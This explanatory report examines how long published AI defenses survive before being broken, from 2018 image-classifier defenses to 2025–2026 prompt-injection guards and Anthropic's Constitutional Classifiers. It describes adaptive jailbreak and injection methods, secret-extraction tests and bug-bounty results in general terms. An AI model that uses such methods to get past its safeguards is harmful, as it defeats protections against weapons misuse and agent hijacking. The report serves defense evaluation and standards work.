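# How soon published AI defenses are broken, and what that means for standards

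## What counts as a broken defense, and when the clock starts

AI defenses are technical measures to prevent misuse of AI systems or to mark and detect what those systems produce. Examples include filters that block dangerous questions to a chatbot, hidden signals in AI-generated pictures, and software that distinguishes students' essays from AI-written ones. Outsiders have defeated many of these defenses within days or months of publication. Others have held longer, and in a few cases people still disagree about whether the defense was broken.

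Standards bodies care how long a defense lasts because a standard takes years to write. The European Commission asked for standards to support the EU's AI Act in May 2023 (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025), and the first one came out more than three years later (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). A certificate under the Act can then stay valid for up to four or five years, depending on the type of system (European Commission, *Article 44*).

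### The kinds of defense

The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) sorts chatbot defenses by whether they act on the prompt, inside the model, or in the system around it. Refusal training acts inside the model. The common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training pushes the model toward the kind of answer they rated well (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *Second Key Update* to the International AI Safety Report, 2025). Developers also devise their own attacks and train the model to refuse them, which is called adversarial training.

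A jailbreak is a way of prompting a deployed model that gets past its defenses, or safeguards. Most jailbreaks work on some requests and fail on others, so researchers measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts (or of targets) on which an attack succeeds. A universal jailbreak is one reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biological weapons. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares commercial models, defines "most" as a success rate above 75% in at least one of the domains tested.

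A classifier is a separate AI model that reads the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks those that score as harmful. Somebody has to choose the score at which blocking starts. A stricter choice stops more attacks but also causes more false positives, which here means harmless requests blocked by mistake.

Agents, AI systems that read web pages or email and then act, are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads to turn it against its user's wishes. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) insist that refusing the whole job is no solution, because the user has done nothing wrong. They ask that a defense keep the agent from carrying out the planted task, let it finish the user's task while under attack, and leave it working about as well as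 before when nobody is attacking. Some defenses wrap outside text in markers and reminders, or screen it with a classifier. Others run a hidden check whose result changes if planted text has taken over the agent, or retrain the model to give less weight to instructions in outside text. Still others redesign the agent so that it plans its steps before it reads anything untrusted.

A watermark is a hidden statistical or pixel-level signal that a developer places in AI output so that software can recognize it later. It fails if an attacker can strip it from AI-made work or forge it onto human work, and Bengio and colleagues report that fairly simple manipulation can do either. Detectors of AI-written text estimate from the wording alone whether a machine wrote a passage, and a false positive means a human author is wrongly accused of using AI.

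Some protections have to be built into the thing they protect, and nobody can patch copies already in circulation. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters (the "weights") of an open-weight model, so a company can't rely on a filter on its own server. Researchers have tried to modify the weights so that later retraining does not easily bring harmful abilities back. Artists can add faint changes to a picture's pixels that spoil it as training material.

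### The attacker reads the paper first

The defender commits first. Once a team publishes a method or ships a product, anyone can study it, while the published version stays the same. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), by Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Madry, shows how that study can lead to an attack. It targeted defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model mislabel them. Much of the vocabulary of AI defense comes from that field. The four researchers looked for reasons each defense might fail, first in its paper and then in its source code, before building an attack tailored to it.

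How well a defense appears to work depends heavily on the choice of test. A static test runs the defense against a fixed list of attacks collected beforehand. In an adaptive attack, someone designs or adjusts the attack for that particular defense. Suppose a team tests its new filter on 500 old jailbreaks and ten get through, an attack success rate of 2%. An attacker then takes the same 500 harmful requests, watches what the filter catches, and rewords them until 450 get through. The attack success rate is now 90%, although the filter has not changed. The 2% was an accurate measure of how well the filter recognizes old attacks, but it is of little use to anyone who expects new ones.

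Real results can come close to the invented ones. The developers of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, reported a 2% attack success rate on a static benchmark. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) reached 96% with an adaptive attack. The gap is sometimes smaller. He and colleagues ran both kinds of test on seven guards, using a small open-weight model. The success rate of the most successful attack on each guard averaged 21.7% in the static tests and 41.8% in the adaptive ones. Some of that rise may come from the choice of cases, since they ran the static attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a subset of 40 vulnerable cases.

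Papers also differ somewhat on what "adaptive" means. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Anish Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner, reserves the word for an attack built after the defense is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works. He and colleagues instead stress feedback, with an adaptive attacker who sees how the agent behaves and revises the attack. Nasr and colleagues tested both advantages on MELON, a guard that runs an agent twice and compares its actions. Their attack succeeded 76% of the time with feedback but no explicit knowledge of the guard, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of the paper and the code. Secrecy would therefore have given MELON's users some protection, but not enough to rely on.

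Success rates also depend on how many tries the attacker gets. Bengio and colleagues, using developers' own figures for models released up to mid-2025, report that prompt injection was succeeding less often, but that attackers with ten tries still got through about half the time. If the tries were independent, a 7% success rate per try would produce that result, and the 2% in the invented example would become 18% over ten tries. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the true figure could well be higher.

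*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing, calls resistance to non-adaptive attacks necessary but not sufficient. A non-adaptive test can therefore show that a defense is broken, but not that it is secure. Adaptive tests cannot fully establish security either, because when a good attacker fails, we learn only that this attacker failed with this budget.

Researchers often run only a weak test of their own defense before they publish it, so the first serious test often comes from other people after publication. One reason, according to Carlini (2020) in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, is that someone who has spent six months on a defense gains nothing by breaking it, since a broken defense is hard to publish. Carlini doesn't accuse anyone of cheating; good attacks take time, and nobody required them.

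### Four findings behind one word

"Broken" can mean that the central claim was false from the start, as it was for many early defenses of image classifiers. Attack software usually follows a gradient, a signal that shows which small change to the input brings the model closer to an error. These defenses scrambled the gradient, and when the software failed, researchers concluded that the errors were gone. Slightly modified software still found them. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) concedes that it can be hard to tell whether a defense has removed the errors or only hidden them. An attacker who can see inside the model should do at least as well as one who cannot, so if only the second succeeds, the defense has probably just scrambled the gradient.

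A defense that fails may still make attacks harder. Nasr and colleagues deliberately ask only whether a defense works, not how hard it is to beat. They would not call a defense secure in the cryptographer's sense if a cluster of processors could beat it in 24 hours. That standard seems right for judging a scientific claim but too strict for deciding whether to switch on a filter, because many would-be abusers will never rent a cluster, and Nasr and colleagues themselves grant that detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks. The *AI Security Leaderboard* tries to estimate how much it costs to beat a defense. Its testers found numerous universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it can give only a minimum cost for the latter two.

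The usual argument for layering defenses is also that it makes attacks more expensive. Bengio and colleagues think that flawed layers can together offer much stronger protection. Nasr and colleagues got past several filters at once and say that adding more does not solve the underlying problem. Both can be right if layers make an attack slower and more expensive but not impossible.

Other breaks are real but narrow. An attack might work only in one language, on one subject, or for someone who holds a copy of the model's weights. Whether it refutes the defense depends on what the defense's makers claimed. Security researchers state the scope of that claim as a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows and can do. An insider's attack doesn't refute a defense that was claimed only to stop outsiders. Carlini complains that conference reviewers reject papers with modest threat models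 and want defenses that work under all of them. In his view, any paper that claims strong results under every threat model is simply wrong. Claims about attacks also need a clear scope. Under the *AI Security Leaderboard*'s rule, a jailbreak counts as universal if it passes the bar in a single domain, so it may fail in others.

Finally, a defense can become less effective without an attacker. Bengio and colleagues note that the effectiveness of protective measures varies over time, as developers change how they build models and as misuse changes. For example, a company might tune a detector of AI-written text on the chatbots of 2023. If students use chatbots with different writing styles three years later, the detector could miss more and more of their essays, even though the original claim may have been accurate when it was published. To say when this detector broke, someone must first decide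 how many misses are too many.

### Starting and stopping the clock

Time-to-break is the time from a defense's publication or launch to the first public demonstration that its central claim fails. Both the start date and the end date involve a choice. For example, the makers of a hypothetical filter called Doorstop claim that no universal jailbreak gets past it. They post a preprint, a paper that hasn't yet been peer reviewed, on March 1, 2025. Four days later, someone announces a jailbreak on social media with a screenshot. A conference accepts the paper on June 1, and a company launches Doorstop in a product on September 1. On October 1, a university group publishes a universal jailbreak in enough detail for others to repeat the test. The first known case of real misuse becomes public on May 1, 2026.

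| Clock starts at | First claim (March 5, 2025) | Reproducible demonstration (October 1, 2025) | First known misuse (May 1, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint (March 1, 2025) | 4 days | 7 months | 14 months |
| Conference acceptance (June 1, 2025) | before the start | 4 months | 11 months |
| Product launch (September 1, 2025) | before the start | 1 month | 8 months |

Four days and fourteen months are both accurate figures for Doorstop, so a rival could quote the first and its press office the second. It is better to start the clock at the preprint or the launch, whichever comes first, because outsiders can then start trying to break the defense, whether or not a conference has accepted the paper.

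The end point is harder to define. A screenshot may show only one lucky answer, which would not disprove a claim about universal jailbreaks. Misuse is the main concern, but people who misuse a system have good reason to hide it, so the first known case may come long after the first actual one. This report therefore uses the first reproducible demonstration, and by that measure Doorstop lasted seven months. The drawback is that researchers who find a way past a biological-weapons filter may deliberately withhold the details, so a break can exist for months before outsiders can check it.

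Even a well-chosen figure for how long a defense lasted depends on how much attention attackers gave it as well as how strong it was. Carlini and three colleagues broke thirteen defenses from the preceding two years in about two months of work, roughly one every four or five days. A defense from early in that period could have gone unbroken for well over a year because no capable person had tried to break it, and then been broken in less than a week. Judged by elapsed time alone, it would look as strong as a defense that had resisted a year of serious attack.

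*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* holds that once a defender modifies a defense, an adaptive attack must account for the new version. A company that patches its filter every month therefore has a series of defenses, each with its own clock. A defense that nobody has broken yet has only a minimum time-to-break, which grows each day. Leaving unbroken defenses out of a collection makes its half-life (the time after which half of its defenses no longer work) look shorter than it is.

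## Research defenses re-tested by attackers who know how they work, 2018 to 2026

### Image classifiers, 2018 to 2024

Systematic re-testing of AI defenses began with image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. The 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine-learning conferences, had thirteen papers on defenses against adversarial examples, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* re-tested nine of them. All nine claimed, based on experiments rather than mathematical proof, to withstand a white-box attacker, one who can read the whole model, including its weights. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner posted their results in February 2018, before the conference met. Six of the defenses failed completely and a seventh failed in part.

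On attacked pictures, accuracy fell to 0% for four of the defenses and to 5% and 9% for two others. The seventh kept 55%, but the three researchers thought its underlying idea offered no protection in principle and attributed the remaining accuracy to imperfections that stopped the best attack from working in practice. All seven had scrambled the gradient that attack software follows. Some included a processing step with no usable gradient, some added randomness so that the gradient changed each time it was computed, and others ran the picture through so many rounds of processing that the gradient shrank to nothing or became uselessly large. In each case the researchers found another way to estimate the gradient, and the models still made the old errors.

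The other two defenses used adversarial training and had not scrambled anything. The better one, by Madry and colleagues, still labeled 47% of pictures correctly when the attacker could change every pixel by about 3% of its range. That isn't secure by most people's standards, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* did not disprove the defense's claims, because Madry and colleagues hadn't promised more than it could do. Adversarial training still holds up in tests, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), but it is hard to apply to large models, doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack, and somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures.

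About a third of defense papers included an adaptive test in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020, but this made surprisingly little difference. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* got past all thirteen defenses it tested, most of which gave no protection at all. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. Defenders commonly reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Carlini wrote at the time that some papers argued at length that their defenses did more than scramble the gradient, and that in every case this was wrong. The four researchers wrote to all thirteen teams before publishing. Twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply.

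*(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) described a defense paper that a leading computer-security conference had just accepted. The accepted paper reported over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits against an attacker who can change each pixel by up to half its full range. Such an attacker can turn every image into the same gray square. No classifier can pick the right one of ten digits from a gray square more than about one time in ten, so the reported accuracy was impossible. The paper also reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without an attack (83%).

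Carlini changed one line of the paper's test code, and the defense's accuracy dropped to 0%. The makers replied that the code they had released was incomplete, and they added a component that the paper did not describe. Changing one line broke that version too. A third version, released in late May 2024, was broken in less than a day.

### Twelve defenses for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and thirteen colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other groups posted a re-test of twelve defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The paper appeared in 2026 at USENIX Security, a computer-security conference. Nasr and colleagues think that testing got worse when researchers moved from image classifiers to chatbots. Most new defenses were tested against either a fixed list of old attacks or general-purpose attack software that nobody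 had adapted to the defense.

Three of the twelve defenses change the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an automatically optimized passage meant to prevent jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are classifiers that screen the model's inputs or outputs.

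Data Sentinel and MELON each depend on a check that the attacker is assumed not to know about. Data Sentinel tells a detector model to repeat a secret word and ignore the incoming text. If the detector doesn't repeat the word, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead, and the system treats the text as hostile.

All the automated attacks ran in a loop in which a program proposed pieces of text, scored how close each came to the goal, and revised the best ones. The first version followed gradients, which Nasr and colleagues found unreliable on text and used against only one defense. The second used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the attacking model for getting closer to the goal. That model could also read the methods section of the paper describing the defense. The third was a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising earlier attempts,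 with up to 800 tries per scenario.

For eight of the defenses, the team used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does everyday jobs with email, calendars and chat messages, some of which contain planted instructions. They ran both AgentDojo's own fixed attack and the search. The AgentDojo percentages in the table are for agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. A dash marks a defense the team tested on another benchmark. Where the date is for a conference, a preprint may have come out earlier.

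| Defense | Published | Re-tested | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | March 2024 | October 2025 | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | October 2024 | October 2025 | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | 2024 | October 2025 | – | 98% |
| StruQ | February 2024 | October 2025 | – | 100% |
| Circuit Breakers | 2024 | October 2025 | – | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | July 2025 | October 2025 | 5% | 96% |
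| Protect AI detector | 2024 | October 2025 | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | April 2025 | October 2025 | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | July 2025 (conference) | October 2025 | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | 2025 | October 2025 | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | May 2025 (conference) | October 2025 | – | over 80% |
| MELON | 2025 (conference) | October 2025 | 0% | 89% |

The figure for Data Sentinel is how often the hijacked model answered the attacker's task correctly. The attack got past the check every time.

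With no defense, the fixed attack succeeded 30% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the search 100%. So Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor barely helped even against the fixed attack. PIGuard helped the most, raising the typical number of tries before a successful attack from 13 to 46, but it also cut the share of ordinary jobs the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

Switching the model helped more than adding most guards did. The search succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini 75% of the time with no guard, and a little under 50% of the time with Spotlighting or PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they have not shown this.

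A re-test date sets only an upper limit on how long a defense took to break. The attacks might well have worked on the day each defense came out, and somebody else may have broken a given defense before October 2025. StruQ had been public for twenty months when this re-test appeared and MetaSecAlign for three. One team tested both and published the results on the same day, so the longer time isn't evidence that StruQ is stronger.

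The team also ran an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part, and together they beat all 40 challenges. They didn't know whether a defense was running. People and the search program both attempted the same 29 scenarios, and people beat all of them while the program beat 69%. That comparison favors the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the program ran only once on each. Only three contestants tried all 29, and only one of them did better than the program, beating 75%.

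Most individual submissions failed, though. In the MELON challenge, 11.1% of submissions against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that reasons before it acts succeeded when no guard was running, compared with 0.4% when MELON was on. In the PromptGuard challenge, however, the success rate was higher with the guard on for five of six models, perhaps because different people tried the two versions. Defenses look far worse when success is reported per challenge rather than per submission, although both rates can be correct.

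### Newer guards and web agents

Six months before the twelve-defense re-test, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, got past eight prompt-injection defenses, each more than half the time. Most later tests also found that adaptive attacks weaken defenses, but the size of the effect varies a good deal. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tested four defenses on two models and found that the attack success rate rose by 8 to 40 percentage points once the attacker could try again.

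He et al. suggest that so many different guards fail because each checks whether a piece of outside text looks or behaves like an attack. The attacker writes that text and can keep rewording it until it no longer does. The attacker can't rewrite the user's request, so the researchers developed a method called RETA, which trains a model to check whether its next action follows from that request.

Training on more attacks isn't enough. In a pilot experiment, He and colleagues had an attacking model generate fresh examples, but it found two tricks that worked and kept producing variations of them. A model trained on those examples became slightly worse at resisting a family of attacks it had not seen, which succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%. For RETA they therefore rewarded the attacking model for variety as well as success. They then ran six kinds of adaptive attack against the finished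 model, and each succeeded less than 10% of the time. That would be far better than any result in the table above, although the models and attacks differ. But the developers ran these tests themselves, on two small models, and developers' own tests also produced the near-zero attack success rates that rose sharply when other defenses were re-tested.

Agents that browse the web can also be attacked through what they see in a picture of the page. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, built pages with ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a notice to sign in again, whose buttons led somewhere harmful. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the harmful step, for instance by typing into a fake sign-in page. Their adaptive attacker succeeded about 92% of the time, averaged over eleven defenses for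 one type of agent and ten for another.

That average overstates how much adaptation mattered. For agents that use both the picture and the page's code, nine of the eleven defenses let through at least 87% of attacks when the attacker used the standard pages and knew nothing about the defense. Several defenses had stopped nearly all attacks on an older benchmark with openly malicious pop-ups. On the new pages, only SnapGuard, published in April 2026, looked strong, with an attack success rate of 15.9% that rose to 80.6% once the attacker adapted. The 15.9% was itself largely an accident, because SnapGuard measures how complex a screenshot looks, and the plain borders in these screenshots caused it to flag them as attacks.

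Zhang and colleagues then retrained one of the failed detectors on their attack pages. It blocked every attack but also flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 76.7% for the other. The retrained detector seems to have been tested only on the standard pages, so its perfect score came from a static test.

### The defenses that held

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, hid three secrets, such as a login token, in the instructions a developer gives a chatbot. An attacking model then tried to extract them, making ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds and learning from the replies. The researchers tested nine configurations, including one with no defense. The only two that leaked nothing in 15,000 attempts included an output filter, which is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the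 developer's instructions.

Among the weaker defenses, screening the user's input failed after 39 rounds, a plain instruction never to reveal credentials failed after 49, and a version of prompt sandwiching lasted until round 277. In a 25-round test, the same sandwich defense leaked only a fragment of its instructions, so it would have looked nearly sound to anyone who stopped there.

The output filter's perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems, because Deep and colleagues detected leaks the same way the filter does, by looking for the secret text in the reply. The filter would therefore catch any reply that counted as a leak. The researchers acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring could have missed a secret that the chatbot spelled out letter by letter or put in code. Most of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's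 product.

One of the failures also seems less serious on inspection. Deep and colleagues tested all the defenses except the filter together. This combination leaked in 23 of 5,000 attempts, but the worst leak scored 0.10 on their scale, where a single secret would have scored 0.30. So it gave away a name or a few phrases, but no secret that the scoring could detect.

A filter written in ordinary code should still outlast a model told to keep a secret, because the filter compares text by a fixed rule that no prompt can change. It works only when the defender can list in advance the exact text to block, such as a password. Nobody can list every way a model could phrase instructions for making a weapon.

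Some newer agent defenses also put the check outside the model, but they check actions instead of text. Progent, for example, compares each step the agent is about to take, such as sending an email, with rules about what the agent may do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection to an older attack in which people slipped database commands into web forms. Programmers solved that problem by changing the software so that it could no longer treat input as a command, rather than by getting better at recognizing hostile input. Ordinary language has no built-in separation between input and commands, so these defenses try to supply it from outside.

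Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on a small open-weight model. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack they wrote by hand to suit Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. They present this as a single small data point, and it may be even weaker evidence than that. An attacker who knows the defense should do at least as well as a list of old attacks, so the tailored attack was probably a poor one.

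The most promising kind of agent defense has had the least serious testing. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and other systems that plan their steps before reading anything untrusted, because in most of their scenarios the planted text could not have changed the plan. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's jobs under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and no injection of the kind it was built to stop succeeded. But these systems suit only some jobs. An agent asked to do whatever the latest email from the boss requires can't finish its plan before it reads the email. And if a user pastes in hostile text, the system will probably treat it as the user's own words.

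### Why weak tests persist

Researchers have little incentive to try to break their own defenses, because a broken defense is still hard to publish, and peer review doesn't make up for this. Carlini estimated that by early 2020 each of the big machine-learning conferences was receiving between fifty and a hundred papers on defenses against adversarial examples. The conferences had too few reviewers who knew how to judge these papers, and with that many submissions, some bad ones get through by luck. The security conference that accepted the impossible gray-square result had accepted another impossible result the year before. That paper reported results for pixel changes of two and a half times the full range, but a pixel can't change by more than its full range.

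Outsiders have little reason to re-test defenses either. Carlini, who had broken more than thirty published defenses by 2024, guessed that hundreds of people could do it and was baffled that so few bothered. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who beat him to breaking the next defense against adversarial examples accepted at a top security conference.

Adaptive tests of language models are also expensive. Standard software can break most defenses of image classifiers with little computation, but nothing comparable exists for text. One well-known gradient-based attack needs about a quarter of a million queries to produce a single short string. Because of the cost, He and colleagues ran their adaptive attacks on only 40 cases. Someone also has to check the results by hand, because an attacking program can learn to raise its score without the attack succeeding. When Nasr and colleagues tested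 StruQ, their program raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing about the defense.

Defenders also can't just download a good attack. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that few earlier adaptive attacks came with runnable code. One that did broke 2 of 80 scenarios, while the paper's own attack broke 6 with a small budget of 25 queries. A team that tested only with the first attack would have made its defense look stronger than it was. AI agents may make good attacks easier to develop, but this helps attackers as well as testers.

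### The defenders' reply

Defenders object that attackers in these studies often have more access and computing power than real ones. That's true of some studies. Nasr and colleagues assume ample computing power on principle, and their search program had access to each filter's confidence that it had found an attack. Zhan and colleagues used white-box attacks, as *AutoPI* (2026) points out, and few criminals have the weights of a commercial model. But the objection doesn't apply to the nine image classifiers of 2018, because their makers had claimed they could withstand white-box attackers.

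Other attackers had much less to work with. Deep and colleagues' attacking model received only the chatbot's replies. Zhang and colleagues described each defense to their attacker but withheld its code and weights, and allowed ten tries per page. The contestants in 2025 didn't know which defense they were facing, if any. Successful attacks didn't always need much computing power either. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the typical successful search took between 14 and 46 queries, depending on the guard.

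An attacker who plants instructions on a web page may never find out what a stranger's agent did with them, which makes it harder to learn from failure, but the attacker can practice on another agent first. Zhang and colleagues refined pages against one agent, then tested them unchanged on two others with the same defenses. On average, the pages still succeeded between 84% and 95% of the time. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* found that, on one of its two models, most of the gain from trying again remained even when the attacker never saw a response.

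The defenders have a better case on the number of tries. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, and 66% at the full budget. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The actual figure is much lower, which suggests that some targets are far harder than others and that extra attempts on those rarely help.

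The defenses in these re-tests also stayed the same while the attacker worked. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can respond if it notices an attack, by closing the account after repeated suspicious requests and patching the vulnerability the next day.

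## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: a public challenge and a rebuilt defense

Anthropic protects its Claude models with a jailbreak defense called Constitutional Classifiers. Since 2025 it has repaired, restructured and largely rebuilt the defense under the same name, and it has published test results for several versions, including some that failed.

The defense is meant only to stop people from using Claude to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) focuses on universal jailbreaks because an amateur would need help with many separate steps and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. A jailbreak that works on only one or two questions would not help such a person much.

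### How the classifiers work

The researchers start with a written list of rules, which they call a constitution. It describes allowed content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as advice on purifying restricted chemicals.

A language model without refusal training then writes training examples for every category on the list, each a question followed by harmless and harmful answers. The researchers have these examples translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model writes new attacks based on descriptions of old ones. The researchers also add ordinary harmless questions from a contractor, which helps reduce false positives.

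They train two classifiers on these examples. The input classifier reads the user's prompt, and its training data includes prompts in which the user tries to set up a code with Claude. The output classifier reads the answer as Claude writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate is too high.

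The system can't resume an answer it has stopped, so its decision to stop depends on the highest estimate so far. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the estimates after each token, the system stops the answer at the first token t for which max(p₁, …, pₜ) exceeds the threshold. Training on this running maximum from the start can be unstable, so Sharma and colleagues first train on the separate estimates and gradually shift to the maximum.

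The list makes the method quick to adapt. To cover another kind of weapon, Anthropic can add it to the list, generate new examples and train again. But the new pair of classifiers has its own weaknesses, and test results from the old pair don't automatically apply to it.

### Three tests

The first test was a two-month bug bounty in 2024, which offered to pay outsiders for finding flaws in a prototype. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, and 183 actively took part. The prize was up to $15,000 for a single technique that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high for relevant detail as the average answer from a model without safeguards. The researchers estimated that participants spent about 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic usually says "over 3,000 hours" because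 of the lower end of that interval.

None of the 113 reports Anthropic received contained answers to all ten questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a product.

The zero depends partly on the requirement to answer all ten questions. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected at the time that a jailbreak for only some of them would also have revealed a worrying gap. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard, and they might well qualify as universal jailbreaks if answering most of the questions were enough. Sharma and colleagues think many of the high-scoring answers were less useful than they looked, because attackers had made them very long or reworded the questions more innocently. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report contained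 answers to more than five questions.

One report at first seemed to succeed completely, but this was because a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues blamed the implementation rather than the classifier. That is fair when judging whether the method works, but a real attacker would still have obtained the answers.

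For the second test, the researchers trained new classifiers on a list about chemical weapons, using a smaller and cheaper model. Anthropic's announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude's refusal training alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

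Some of those prompts used tricks the researchers had kept out of the training data, and some targeted classifiers specifically. The low success rate therefore suggests the classifiers recognized more than the attacks they had trained on. But the test was static, with no attackers who could keep adjusting their prompts.

The third test included such attackers. On February 3, 2025, Anthropic put a version of the defense focused on chemical weapons online for a week and invited the public to break it. The challenge had eight questions, or levels, and an automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough. Two days in, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

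Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. All 339 had passed the first level, so the number who tried was probably higher. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak. It considered a second participant's jailbreak borderline because it involved feeding Claude parts of the final answer and needed substantial changes for some other questions.

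### Six days or thousands of hours

Both "broken in days" and "thousands of hours of resistance" accurately describe this record. The thousands of hours usually refer to the 2024 prototype. They are evidence that the method can make universal jailbreaks very hard to find if its owner is willing to refuse nearly half of all traffic. The six days refer to the public version, which had a universal jailbreak that outsiders could find within a week.

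The two phrases also measure different things, hours of attack and calendar time. The public demonstration involved about 3,700 hours of attack over seven days, while the bounty involved about 4,720 over two months. If the participants worked at a steady pace, the public version had withstood about 2,600 hours by the end of the fifth day, so "thousands of hours" is accurate even for the version that lasted less than a week.

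Neither total shows how much work one attacker needs. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), each of the four successful participants spent at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. After passing the other seven questions, each needed at least three more hours for the last one, so even the successful techniques needed adjusting from one question to the next. But fifty hours is a small obstacle for someone prepared to spend months on a weapon. The better argument for the defense is that such a person would have no grader and that Anthropic could respond to the attack, whereas it left the classifiers unchanged during the demonstration.

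The public version's time-to-break was therefore under a week, or ten days if measured to February 13, when Anthropic confirmed the result. The break was consistent with the company's announcement, which had said that the classifiers might not prevent every universal jailbreak. But it showed that the prototype's perfect record was little evidence of how well a different version with the same name would hold up.

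### Deployment and repair

Anthropic first deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), they initially covered only biological weapons, while the version the public had attacked covered chemical weapons. The safeguards report states that there is "no guarantee" that the deployed system is as robust as the tested one. The deployed classifiers were smaller, and Anthropic wanted them to produce fewer false positives. The version awaiting release scored 98.3% on recorded attacks from an earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for its predecessor, but this was another static test.

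Anthropic expected effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks of the deployed version to be available on no more than about one day in every five to ten, because it would find and repair them quickly. This seems more useful than a promise of robustness, since it allows for breaks and limits how long they last. To check it, an outsider would need a log of when each break became known and when the repair reached users.

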